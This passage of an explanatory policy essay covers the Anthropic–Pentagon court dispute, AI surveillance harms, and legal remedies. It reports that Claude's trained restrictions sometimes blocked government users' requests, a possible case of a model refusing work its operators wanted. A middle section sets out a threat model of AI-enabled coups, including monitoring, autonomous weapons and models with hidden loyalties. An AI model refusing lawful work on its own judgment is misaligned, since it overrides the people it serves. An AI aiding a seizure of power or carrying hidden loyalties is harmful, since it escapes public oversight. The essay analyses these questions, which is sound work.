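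In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed Claude's training. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The military also needs new versions of Claude, and each one gives Anthropic another chance to shape the model's behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive.

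The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million even though the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the Pentagon acted against it only after the talks failed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive, deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

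The California ruling doesn't protect Anthropic from the second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

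### Surveillance as a present harm

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry security camera image to his driver's license photo. Williams had not been in the shop. The police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

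Much of this fits the deployment framing. The software was far from the frontier, and detectives could have prevented the arrest by checking where Williams had been. Better software and procedures make such mistaken arrests rarer, but they don't address surveillance that correctly identifies everyone at a protest. Civil liberties groups object to that too, because people who know someone is recording them may stay home.

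Rules aimed at catastrophic risks mostly leave out surveillance. A government's use of a frontier model to monitor its citizens would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk unless the model also did something like carry out a cyberattack. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not track a model's ability to monitor a population. Rules on specific uses of AI also have gaps. Colorado's new law leaves out policing, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Surveillance can therefore fall outside both kinds of rule, especially when the customer is a state.

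### How monitoring could make a seizure of power permanent

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had a huge network of informers and about 91,000 full-time employees, or about one for every 180 people in a population of some 16 million. Suppose an AI system could read one person's messages and location records for a cent a day, a price invented for illustration. Monitoring 340 million Americans would then cost about $1.2 billion a year, a tiny share of the military budget. If each human analyst could watch 100 people, the same task would take 3.4 million analysts.

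The argument from cheap monitoring to permanent power goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs police, soldiers and officials to cooperate. Some of them may refuse, leak plans or change sides.
2. AI could do much of their work. Monitoring would find opponents before they could organize, and autonomous weapons would not refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. The new ruler could watch the remaining officials and officers just as closely, which would make a coup from within harder.
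4. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolt, a split in the elite, a struggle over succession or defeat in war. With the first two largely blocked, a regime might last indefinitely.

Anthropic's two restrictions correspond to the two kinds of work in the second step. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a broader version of this argument. They are most concerned about AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with loyalties their makers have hidden, and a small group's exclusive access to the best models. In a coup, unlike in gradual disempowerment, somebody deliberately takes power.

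Some evidence supports the second step. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more face recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This suggests that monitoring with fairly simple AI helps an existing regime.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace dispute the idea that AI makes dictators more secure. They argue that dictators already get bad information because frightened people hide what they think. An AI system trained on what people say under censorship may repeat the regime's own assumptions back to it and make them seem more objective than they are. This would make a dictatorship more likely to blunder, but a government that badly misunderstands its people can still arrest anyone who organizes against it.

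The weakest step in the argument is the claim that such a regime would be permanent. No regime has had such tools for long, AI doesn't settle who succeeds a ruler, and foreign enemies would have AI as well. A lasting dictatorship in one country would also be an existential catastrophe only if it came to dominate other countries or they became lasting dictatorships too. But someone who doubts that such a regime would last forever might still go to great lengths to avoid one that lasted fifty years.

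### What each view asks for

People who treat surveillance as a present harm ask mainly for limits on the state and its data:

- Warrants. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need one to obtain someone's past location records from a phone company. Agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. A bill to stop this passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate.
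- Privacy law that limits what companies collect, since data that nobody has stored can't be sold to an agency.
- Bans on particular uses, such as live face recognition in public places, or arrests based only on a match.

People who fear a seizure of power also want limits on the most capable models. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and check them for hidden loyalties, and that governments avoid relying on a single supplier. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan told the D.C. Circuit that the company trains Claude to respect privacy and political freedom. Limits trained into a model work even when the official in charge ignores the law, but they give the developer influence over the state, which alarmed the Pentagon.

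The two sets of demands complement each other. A warrant requirement would have done little for Robert Williams, since the police already had his photo, but it could stop an agency from building a nationwide database. It would restrain a law-abiding government much better than one that was seizing power and ignoring judges. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had fought to keep discrimination as a risk in the EU's code of practice, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic.

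People can also cite the risk of catastrophe to argue for more surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom suggested that if technology let individuals easily cause mass destruction, preventing it might require monitoring everyone almost constantly. He acknowledged that this could help a despot. A policymaker who counts only engineered pandemics as catastrophes might accept that risk to prevent one, so treating AI as a catastrophic threat does not by itself protect anyone's privacy.

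### Who should decide what is lawful

The government argues that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Neither the voters who can remove a president nor the judges who can overrule one can remove Anthropic's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time when it needed an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the Trump administration, says a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

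This is a good argument against letting a company decide. Critics of the AI industry have long complained that private firms have too much power over public decisions, and a company can remove restrictions as easily as it adds them. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

The argument is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company than to label Anthropic a supply risk. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that contractors also use Claude in their Pentagon work, and that examining every such use would be slow and uncertain.

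It also assumes that the law is clear and that officials follow it. For years, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of a 2001 law. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program. Until then, officials could have told a supplier in good faith that it was lawful. In practice, "all lawful uses" means whatever uses the government's lawyers think are lawful, at least until a court disagrees.

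### When a contract is the only limit

On the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI listed three red lines, including mass domestic surveillance, but the contract allowed "all lawful purposes". After protests, OpenAI added terms under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new terms cover personal data bought from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

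These terms address Anthropic's concern about purchased data more directly than "all lawful uses" does. But an analyst might give a model the location records of everyone in a city to find one foreign agent, and also learn who attends which mosque or union meeting. It is unclear whether that would count as intentional surveillance, and Tech Policy Press raises the same doubt about data collected incidentally. The digital rights group EFF objects to relying on the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" because the government has its own view of what those laws allow.

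Even a well-written clause is hard to enforce. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude. An Anthropic executive once asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the government still cited the question as a reason for distrust. The people a clause protects usually can't enforce it either, because they are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn of a breach.

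The Pentagon can also switch suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by September 2026, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic within weeks. One company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, and they have more to lose by refusing if the appeals ruling stands.

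If every supplier agreed to all lawful uses, Americans would still be protected by the Constitution, existing surveillance law and any limits Congress added. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks for firmer limits in the annual defense bill. A law requiring a warrant for purchased data would apply whichever company supplied the model, and courts could enforce it regardless of what Anthropic or OpenAI had agreed to.
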